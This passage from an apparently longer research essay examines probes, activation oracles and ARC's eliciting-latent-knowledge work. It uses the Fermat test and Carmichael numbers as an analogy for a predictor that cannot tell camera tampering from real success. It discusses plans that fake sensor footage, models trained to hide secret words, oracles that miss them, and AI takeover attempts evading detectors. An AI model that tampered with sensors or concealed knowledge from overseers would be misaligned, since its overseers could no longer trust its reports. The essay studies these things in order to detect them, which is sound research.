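But the measure has the same weaknesses as V. Alain and Bengio's linear probes classified handwritten digits more accurately from the activations of an untrained network than from the raw image, so by this measure the untrained network would have information beyond the image. Adding an untrained network's activations to the baseline would deal with this.

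Facts that are easy to read from the input cause the opposite problem. Suppose Y is whether N ends in 3. A probe can read this from the digits, so the activations add 0 bits even if the network has worked out the last digit and relies on it. A result of zero shows that the probe didn't need the network, not that the network doesn't know the fact. If tampering were obvious from a plan, the SmartVault's predictor would score zero even if it noticed the tampering.

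### Changing the input

None of these comparisons reliably rules out the probe that detects ladders. A network that recognises objects may make ladders much easier to detect than they are in the raw footage, and the probe would then beat the baselines. The obvious test is to change the plan while keeping the ladder, for example by removing the thief.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines a weak and a strong form of decodability. A fact is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well on new examples of the same kind as its training examples. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it well after someone changes the part of the input that the fact depends on. Suppose a probe has to predict the height of the object a robot is supposed to pick up, and in training that object was always a red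 mug. A probe that only tracks the red mug passes the weak test but fails the strong one when the instruction changes to a blue bowl.

Researchers trained a probe on π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, to predict how much of the task remained. On ordinary runs the probe had an R² of 0.95, and more complex probes at the same layer did far better on the true labels than on shuffled ones. The researchers then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same. A robot moving a pear makes no progress on the apple task, but the probe's predictions hardly changed, so it had probably relied on the images alone.

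They trained a second probe at a later layer and included changed instructions, which they labelled as no progress. It responded correctly to the changes, but its R² on ordinary runs fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress is strongly decodable. That seems too generous, because their definition rules out retraining. Every changed instruction also had the same label, so the second probe may have learned to detect when an instruction doesn't match the scene. A better test would need runs in which the robot is partway through the new task, which they say would have to be collected separately. Even then, decoding progress wouldn't show that the robot uses the information. When they altered activations to signal more progress, its actions did not change as intended.

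### Facts learned in training

The tests so far concern facts about the input. Language models also seem to know facts that they learned in training, such as who wrote a book, and the text of a question usually doesn't contain the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows such a fact by how often it ranks right answers above wrong ones. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers,

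K = (number of pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (number of pairs)

where each pair consists of one right answer and one plausible wrong one. They argue that this is better evidence of knowledge than judging answers one at a time, because a model can be sure that one answer is wrong without knowing which is right.

"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" compares external and internal methods of judging whether an answer is correct. An external method uses only the probabilities the model gives to its outputs, such as its probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can use the model's activations, and the one in the paper is a linear probe. If the internal method scores higher than every external one, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

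One question asks who produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The Gemma model's probability of producing the answer was higher for the right one in 3 pairs, its probability of replying "True" was higher for the right one in 5, and the probe's score was higher for the right one in all 8.

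Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with up to 1,000 different sampled answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best external method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

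The linear probe is unlikely to have supplied the facts itself. It learned from 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test, and the researchers also removed overlaps such as a person who was the subject of one question about marriage and the answer to another. The probe therefore could not have learned from its training questions that a couple in the test were married.

The probe may, however, have learned to recognise right answers by their wording. Every right answer in its training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were random samples from the model. When the model never produced the dataset's answer in the test, the researchers added it by hand. A probe that had learned to favour the dataset's way of writing names would rank these added answers too highly, and removing overlapping questions wouldn't prevent this.

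This can't easily explain all the results. When the probe chose among answers that the model itself had produced, it was right on 23.7 per cent of questions, compared with 22.3 per cent for choosing the most probable answer. That gain is real but much smaller than the headline gap. The probe was also trained on labelled examples and the external methods were not, which may explain part of the gap. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a scorer trained on only the text of the same examples, with the wrong answers written in the dataset's style.

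### Reporters with knowledge of their own

A reporter built from a language model may be able to answer a question without any activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether activations let such reporters provide anything more. They call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

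In a repeat of a common test, a reporter had to answer questions, such as what currency a country uses, from another model's activations. A reporter trained by the LatentQA method was right 64 per cent of the time on average when it and the model it read were both versions of Llama. An ordinary copy of Llama given only the text also scored 64 per cent. With Ministral, another model, the ordinary copy scored 68 per cent and the reporter 61.

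Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. The average score was again about 64 per cent. The reporter could therefore have recovered the text and answered from its own knowledge, much as ARC's human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and reports what a person would believe.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the model being read on biographies of invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. The reporter hadn't been trained on these biographies, and it scored 0 per cent on every kind of question. In another version, the names suggested one background and the biographies gave another. The reporter's answers fitted the names better than the biographies. Finally, they trained only the reporter on the biographies, and it answered 12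 to 45 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the kind of question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of this was probably luck.

These failures may be due to how the reporters were trained. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained reporters on about a million examples of several kinds. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it reads, with some additional training. The researchers put placeholder tokens in its prompt and add the activations they want to ask about at those positions:

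h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation from the other model, and the scaling gives both the same length. The training questions were about a model's instructions, simple properties such as whether a review was positive, and the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

The most informative test used 20 versions of the language model Gemma, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompts or the training text, so an oracle couldn't find it by reconstructing the input. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of inspecting the model's internals. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the oracle could have named any word. In another test, the oracle correctly reported a hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared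 with 52 per cent. This is weaker evidence, because the instruction was in the prompt in base64, a simple text encoding, and a capable oracle could have recovered and decoded it.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles could report biographical facts that researchers had trained into a model, so not all reporters are limited to the 0 per cent in Li and colleagues' experiment. As a more general test, Li and colleagues suggest finding inputs that the two models answer differently. If the reporter changes its answer when it receives the other model's activations, it is probably reading them.

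### Reporters that leave things out

A reporter's training can also make it miss what the network knows. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the language model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained oracles on these versions' activations, expecting each oracle to specialize in the version it had learned from. The table shows the clearest case, in which the models had trained only on the guessing game and gave helpful hints.

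| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Named the word | Named it or came close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became especially bad at reporting "leaf". When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", this oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability. One plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was in the background of every training example and never helped to answer a question. Linear probes could still find the word in the oracle's own activations. Undoing the additional training in layers 18 to 23 of the oracle did the most to restore the word to its answers.

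Linear probes on the original activations identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even when the model was discussing something unrelated. But Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the same models supplied both the training and the test examples. A probe could have learned to recognise each model by some other trace of its training and matched that trace to the right word, just as the overseer's probe matched ladders to tampering. Testing the probe on a separately trained model that hid the same word would show whether it detects the word or only recognises the model.

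The oracle trained on the original model provides better evidence that the activations contained the word, because it wasn't trained on activations from the models with secrets. When a model gives a hint, an oracle might recover the hint and guess the word from it, as a human player would. But this oracle still did well when the models that gave hints wrote uninformative text instead. So the oracles that missed the word failed to report something they could have read. An overseer who trained a reporter on the predictor she suspected might likewise make the reporter less likely to mention the tampering.

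## When success depends on a fact that no efficient procedure can recover

Better training might fix an oracle that misses a hidden word, but it wouldn't help if a network's success depended on a fact that no efficient procedure could recover. The factor example isn't quite such a case, because a network that copies the digits of N does its job equally well whatever Y is. In 2022 Paul Christiano described a closer case, based on an old method for recognising prime numbers, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

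### The Fermat test

To test whether a number n is prime, pick a random whole number a smaller than n, raise it to the power n, and find the remainder after dividing by n. The number passes if

aⁿ = a (mod n)

Repeated squaring makes this test quick even when n has hundreds of digits. By Fermat's little theorem, every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. If 15 were prime, the remainder would be 2.

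A few composite numbers pass for every a. These are the Carmichael numbers, which *Ghostbusting Old Factoring Ideas* defines as products of two or more distinct primes p for which p − 1 always divides n − 1. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. No prime appears in it twice, and 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

To see why 561 passes, start with the prime 11. If 11 doesn't divide a, Fermat's theorem implies that a¹⁰ = 1 (mod 11), and so

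a⁵⁶¹ = (a¹⁰)⁵⁶ × a = a (mod 11)

If 11 does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave remainder 0. The same argument works for 3 and 17. So all three primes divide a⁵⁶¹ − a, and because they are distinct, their product 561 divides it too. This last step can fail when a prime is repeated. The only prime factor of 9 is 3, and 3 − 1 divides 9 − 1, but 2⁹ = 512 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 9, so 9 does not divide 2⁹ − 2.

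A prime and a Carmichael number therefore pass for different reasons. When n is prime, its only prime factor p is n itself, so p − 1 equals n − 1 and must divide it. When n is 561, p − 1 has to divide n − 1 for each of three prime factors, which Christiano regards as a set of favourable coincidences.

Such coincidences are rare. Shallue and Webster, in *Algorithms for Carmichael Numbers*, found 308,279,939 Carmichael numbers below 10²⁴. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes in the same range, or roughly 60 trillion for each Carmichael number. Someone who ran the test on a billion random numbers of this size would almost certainly not find one. They might invent the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers pass, and then define "prime" as a number that passes the test.

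This works until they search for something unusual. Suppose they want a prime greater than 2 that is the sum of two positive cubes. There isn't one, because

x³ + y³ = (x + y)(x² − xy + y²)

and both brackets are greater than 1 unless x and y are both 1. But a search that relies on the Fermat test still finds an answer. It returns 1,729, which is 1³ + 12³ and also 7 × 13 × 19, a Carmichael number. Algebra exposes the mistake here, but the same thing can happen with any property that is rare among primes and common among composite numbers.

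### A world with no better test

Suppose there were no better primality test than the Fermat test, and a network learned to predict which numbers pass it by running the test. The network's success would depend on primality in the sense that the only known way to explain how often numbers pass (about once in 1,420 tries for random 617-digit numbers) is to work out how common primes are. But when a particular number passes, no efficient procedure in this world can determine whether it is a prime or a Carmichael number. Access to the network's activations doesn't help, because each step is only a multiplication and a remainder, and the factors never appear.

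In this world, usable information gives a misleadingly good result. About 1.8 per cent of the numbers below 10²⁴ are prime, so the entropy of "n is prime" for a random n in that range is about 0.13 bits. Once a decoder has seen the test result, the remaining uncertainty is around 10⁻¹⁴ bits. By that measure, the network knows almost perfectly which numbers are prime. But suppose a search picks the numbers, and half of those that pass the test are Carmichael numbers. The uncertainty about a number that passes is then a full bit, and no efficient decoder can reduce it. An overseer who measured the network on random inputs would have had no warning of this.

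### How the Miller–Rabin test separates the two

In reality, a small extension of the Fermat test tells primes from Carmichael numbers. In the Miller–Rabin test, anyone who finds that aⁿ⁻¹ leaves 1 goes on to halve the exponent repeatedly and looks at what the smaller powers leave. For n = 561 and a = 2:

| Power | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

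Each row is the square of the one below it modulo 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. If a prime n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), it must divide one of the two factors, so the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 must be composite.

The number 67 can also be used to find factors of 561, because 66 × 68 = 8 × 561. The factor 66 shares with 561 is 33, and the factor 68 shares with it is 17. For any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of the possible values of *a* show that it isn't prime, so testing twenty random values leaves less than one chance in a trillion of mistaking it for a prime.

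The Fermat test is therefore not an example of two mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart. Christiano wrote in 2022 that he had no such examples and would love to see some.

### From primes to sensors

The example matters because of a proposal ARC made in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. A system predicts what cameras watching a diamond will show if a plan is carried out. On ordinary plans, the predicted images agree with one another because they all reflect the same room. When someone tampers with the cameras, the images agree because that person designed a convincing fake. If the predictor uses different mechanisms in these two cases, an overseer could look for plans on which the usual mechanism isn't responsible for the good footage, without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

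Christiano asks what would happen if the predictor were like the Fermat test:

| Searching for primes | Choosing plans for the SmartVault |
|---|---|
| A number passes the test | The predictor forecasts footage of the diamond |
| The number is prime | The diamond is there |
| The number is a Carmichael number | Someone has tampered with the cameras |
| A search adds a property that few primes have | A search looks for plans with excellent footage |

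One commenter objected that this would be an ordinary gap in the AI's abilities, and that more data would fix it. If no Carmichael number appears in training, the AI can't be expected to handle one, just as it couldn't be expected to foresee a kind of camera interference that never appeared in its data. Christiano answered that if a predictor can't foresee the effect of some interference, it won't lead anyone to choose that interference. He is worried about a predictor that correctly forecasts good footage after tampering by using the same calculation it learned on ordinary plans. Similarly, the Fermat test gives the right remainder for 561, a Carmichael number, without any training on such numbers.

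A better reason to doubt the analogy is that tampering has many parts, while the primality of a number has little internal structure for a calculation to pass through. A predictor that forecasts footage of a fake screen would normally have to keep track of the screen. Christiano calls the situation extremely weird, but ARC was looking for methods that work in the worst case, so even a strange possibility mattered to it.

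If this possibility is real, better training couldn't produce a direct translator, a reporter that answers from the predictor's own model of the world, because gradient descent couldn't learn to give honest answers even if they were rewarded. Interpretability research would also fail, because even a complete understanding of the predictor's steps wouldn't reveal which plans involve tampering. Methods in which AI systems debate one another or help people reason might fail more safely, by producing systems that are merely less capable than ones that plan with an opaque predictor. However, Christiano thinks a large enough gap in capability could itself be catastrophic unless developers coordinated.

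### Are distinct mechanisms always distinguishable?

ARC hoped to prove that this can't happen. Its "plan A" was to show that an efficient procedure can always distinguish any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

He had some reasons for hope. It would be odd for hidden structure to affect what a circuit does without being detectable, and in every case he knew of, there was an efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart. Determinants are one example. A table of numbers with a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row has the determinant ad − bc. This is zero if the top row contains only zeros, whatever is in the bottom row. It can also be zero by coincidence, as when the rows are 1, 2 and 3, 6 and the two products cancel. Replacing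 every non-zero entry with a random number and recalculating distinguishes the two cases. The table with the row of zeros still gives 0, but the other almost certainly won't. With rows of 5, 2 and 7, 3, for instance, it gives 15 − 14 = 1.

But a claim about every possible circuit has consequences for number theory, physics and neural networks, and Christiano thought a claim that broad was probably false. The lack of counterexamples isn't strong evidence for it. Nobody has said precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct, so few people can look for counterexamples, and anyone who finds an apparent one can change the categories to exclude it.

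His other doubt was about finding the procedure. In the determinant case, the procedure amounts to a short instruction to repeat the original calculation with certain numbers randomised. Christiano would like a similar instruction, shorter than the Fermat test itself, that turns the Fermat test into a correct one. He thinks this is most plausible for a randomised version of a method called AKS, which puts a + X in place of a:

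(a + X)ⁿ = a + Xⁿ (mod n)

X is a symbol rather than a number, so the two sides must match term by term. They match when n is prime. When n is 561 and a is 1, the left side has an X³ term with a coefficient of 29,269,240, which isn't a multiple of 561, so 561 fails the test. To keep the calculation short, the test treats some small power of X as equal to 1.

Nobody has an automatic way to get from Fermat's equation to this one, though the step looks small. People knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found tests that work on Carmichael numbers. An automatic method would have had to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls a tall order.

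A comment collected in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies* distinguishes two kinds of efficient algorithm. The first takes an input and identifies which mechanism a given model uses on it. The second takes a model and produces an algorithm of the first kind for it. Tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers are of the first kind, but nobody knows how to build the second. Benton points out that an overseer would need the second, because a test is useless if nobody can produce it.

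Christiano agreed with much of this but thought the second request was too strong as it stands. If someone had scrambled a model's workings, there might be no efficient algorithm for unscrambling them. He was willing to give the program-writing algorithm a hint, such as the key to the scrambling, as long as the hint was no harder to learn than the model. If gradient descent had found the scrambled model, it should be able to find the key as well. This allowance is reasonable for a trained model, but the Fermat test remains the difficult case because it contains no key to find.

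### What ARC has published since

The closest thing to a formal version is a conjecture about explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. It considers circuits that map 3n bits to 3n bits, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

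If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that does so too. We would expect about a thousand such cases, and for a random circuit the chance of none at all is roughly

e^(−2ⁿ) = e^(−1,024) ≈ 10^(−445)

A circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason when a circuit has the property, in the sense that some efficient checker accepts a short piece of advice for every such circuit but rejects all advice for 99 per cent of random circuits. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) extends the idea to wide networks with random weights.

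A proof of this conjecture wouldn't settle the question about mechanisms, because an explanation of why a circuit behaves surprisingly overall needn't reveal which mechanism operates on a particular input. In the imagined world, people could explain why so many numbers pass the Fermat test and still be unable to tell whether 561 was prime. The conjecture also doesn't include a method for finding the advice.

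ARC's later work moved further away. *Competing with sampling* (2025) discusses how to estimate, without random sampling, the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, as judged by a separate detector. It acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might find ways to fool the detector. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports progress on this kind of estimation. For simple networks with random weights, ARC can now estimate the average output without running the network, and for wide networks the result is more accurate than sampling. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder.

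In June 2026 Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described where this leaves the original plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He lists detecting unusual mechanisms as an optional part of ARC's agenda, says that it is mostly set aside for now, and adds that nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Planted behaviour is a separate worry because, as Winer notes, most cryptographers think any program can be disguised so thoroughly that no efficient inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs. His post was still the newest on ARC's blog in mid-November.

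Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that explanations of neural networks won't be much harder to find than the networks were. He thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less likely than not. He still believes that explanations will help to define training goals in terms of what causes an observation, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

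In a discussion below that post, Christiano describes asking an estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimated probability should jump when a model begins a takeover attempt, even though the estimator has no concept of trying to take over. He makes an exception for a takeover that people wouldn't notice even if they investigated. The Fermat test was meant to illustrate this case, which Christiano says still needs philosophical work.

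Practical attempts include *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), in which researchers trained detectors to use a model's internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in training. The detectors did very well on some tasks, but none did well on all. This suggests that finding a good detector is hard even when researchers have built the unusual behaviour into the model themselves. It doesn't bear directly on the theoretical question, because a detector can fail when a better one exists.

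### A catastrophe that nobody knew about

The standard introduced at the start forbids only knowingly catastrophic action. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor works like the Fermat test, and the search settles on a plan that produces perfect footage even though the diamond is missing. No efficient decoder can tell this plan from a good one. No value inside the predictor distinguishes tampering from good footage, so no later computation can use such a value, and an honest reporter would have no tampering to report. By every definition except unrestricted decodability, the predictor doesn't know about the tampering, so the system meets the standard even though the diamond is gone.

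There is a decent case for accepting this. We don't blame a person for flipping a switch that someone had secretly wired to a bomb, and it seems odd to blame a machine for missing something that no feasible computation could have revealed. Developers can't work towards a standard that no training could satisfy. Calling the failure ignorance at least suggests the remedy of finding a better test, as mathematicians did for primes.

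Christiano has some sympathy with this view. If knowledge were clearly defined, he could imagine not counting this as an alignment failure, just as he wouldn't count a nuclear war that an equally capable person in the AI's place would also have started. But he thinks people should be very hesitant to make that exception while the concept is so vague, because it invites "sweeping all failures into the gaps that we don't understand". A competent AI would still have carried out a creative plan that took power away from humanity, and he cares more about preventing that than about how it is classified.

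The comparison with the light switch also leaves out the effect of searching. Flipping switches doesn't make it more likely that somebody has wired one to a bomb, but searching for plans with good footage does make tampering more likely if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond. Similarly, about one in 60 trillion random numbers that pass the Fermat test is a Carmichael number, but every sum of two cubes greater than 2 that passes the test is one. The system may not know that this particular plan is bad, but its designers can know that their search favours bad plans.

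So a standard could also forbid running such a search without good evidence that it is safe, just as the law punishes recklessness as well as intent. That would close the gap in principle, but someone would have to estimate how often the search ends in tampering. The obvious way to do that is to inspect a sample of its plans, which would require a discriminator that doesn't exist.

### Making do without a discriminator

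Christiano suggests several ways to proceed if distinct mechanisms turn out to be indistinguishable. One is to harden the sensors until tampering is more difficult than the task. The 2021 report was wary of relying on extra cameras, but the job is a little easier than it sounds because people would only need to decide whether a particular record of actions and observations could be the result of tampering. They could reject anything that looked avoidably strange, and they wouldn't need a sensor that always detects a robot rebellion. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses.

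One commenter proposed putting a tag in the diamond. The tag would hold a secret key and continually prove, by flashes of light, that it still had the key. A thief would have to extract the key or divert the signal in the time between two frames of a high-speed camera, which would make one kind of fake very hard to produce. The equivalent for a goal such as human wellbeing is less clear, because wellbeing is not an object that can be tagged.

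Christiano has two larger worries about hardening sensors. If a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up stored in some data centre, AI systems could rewrite it after a successful rebellion, however hardened the sensor was. He is also frightened by the idea of a world in which the most capable AI systems would all tamper if the balance of physical power did not stop them.

A less demanding goal is to make the sensors hard enough to tamper with that nobody could do it by accident. Tampering would then happen only if the system proposing the plans (the proposer) aimed at it, and a proposer that aims at tampering can presumably tell it from honest work. If so, overseers could look for the missing distinction in the proposer. But if a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer might be able to achieve success without distinguishing them either. The primality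 example doesn't carry over easily to proposers, though, so this may be a separate problem with a better answer.

ARC researchers have also considered detecting tampering by its fragility. An overseer could delete parts of a plan and check whether the predicted camera images still match. If someone carries out only half of an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. Half of a plan to fake the footage may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. But the overseer would also reject some honest plans. If a thief is trying to fake the footage and the AI plans to defend every camera, half of that plan leaves half of the cameras undefended, and the images disagree.

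The remaining suggestion is to assume that the AI "knows what's going on" and then check that it does. Researchers would define knowledge so that it covers the cases they fear, design methods that detect any tampering the AI knows about, and separately verify that the AI understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply. For example, they might show that it has a mechanical understanding of what it predicts that rules out anything like the Fermat test. Or they might define knowledge as the ability to answer certain questions honestly, and monitor how hard those questions are for the AI to answer. Christiano describes this suggestion as a vague catch-all. It relies on the word "know" as heavily as the safety standard does, but a system that doesn't understand its situation fails the check instead of being excused for its ignorance.
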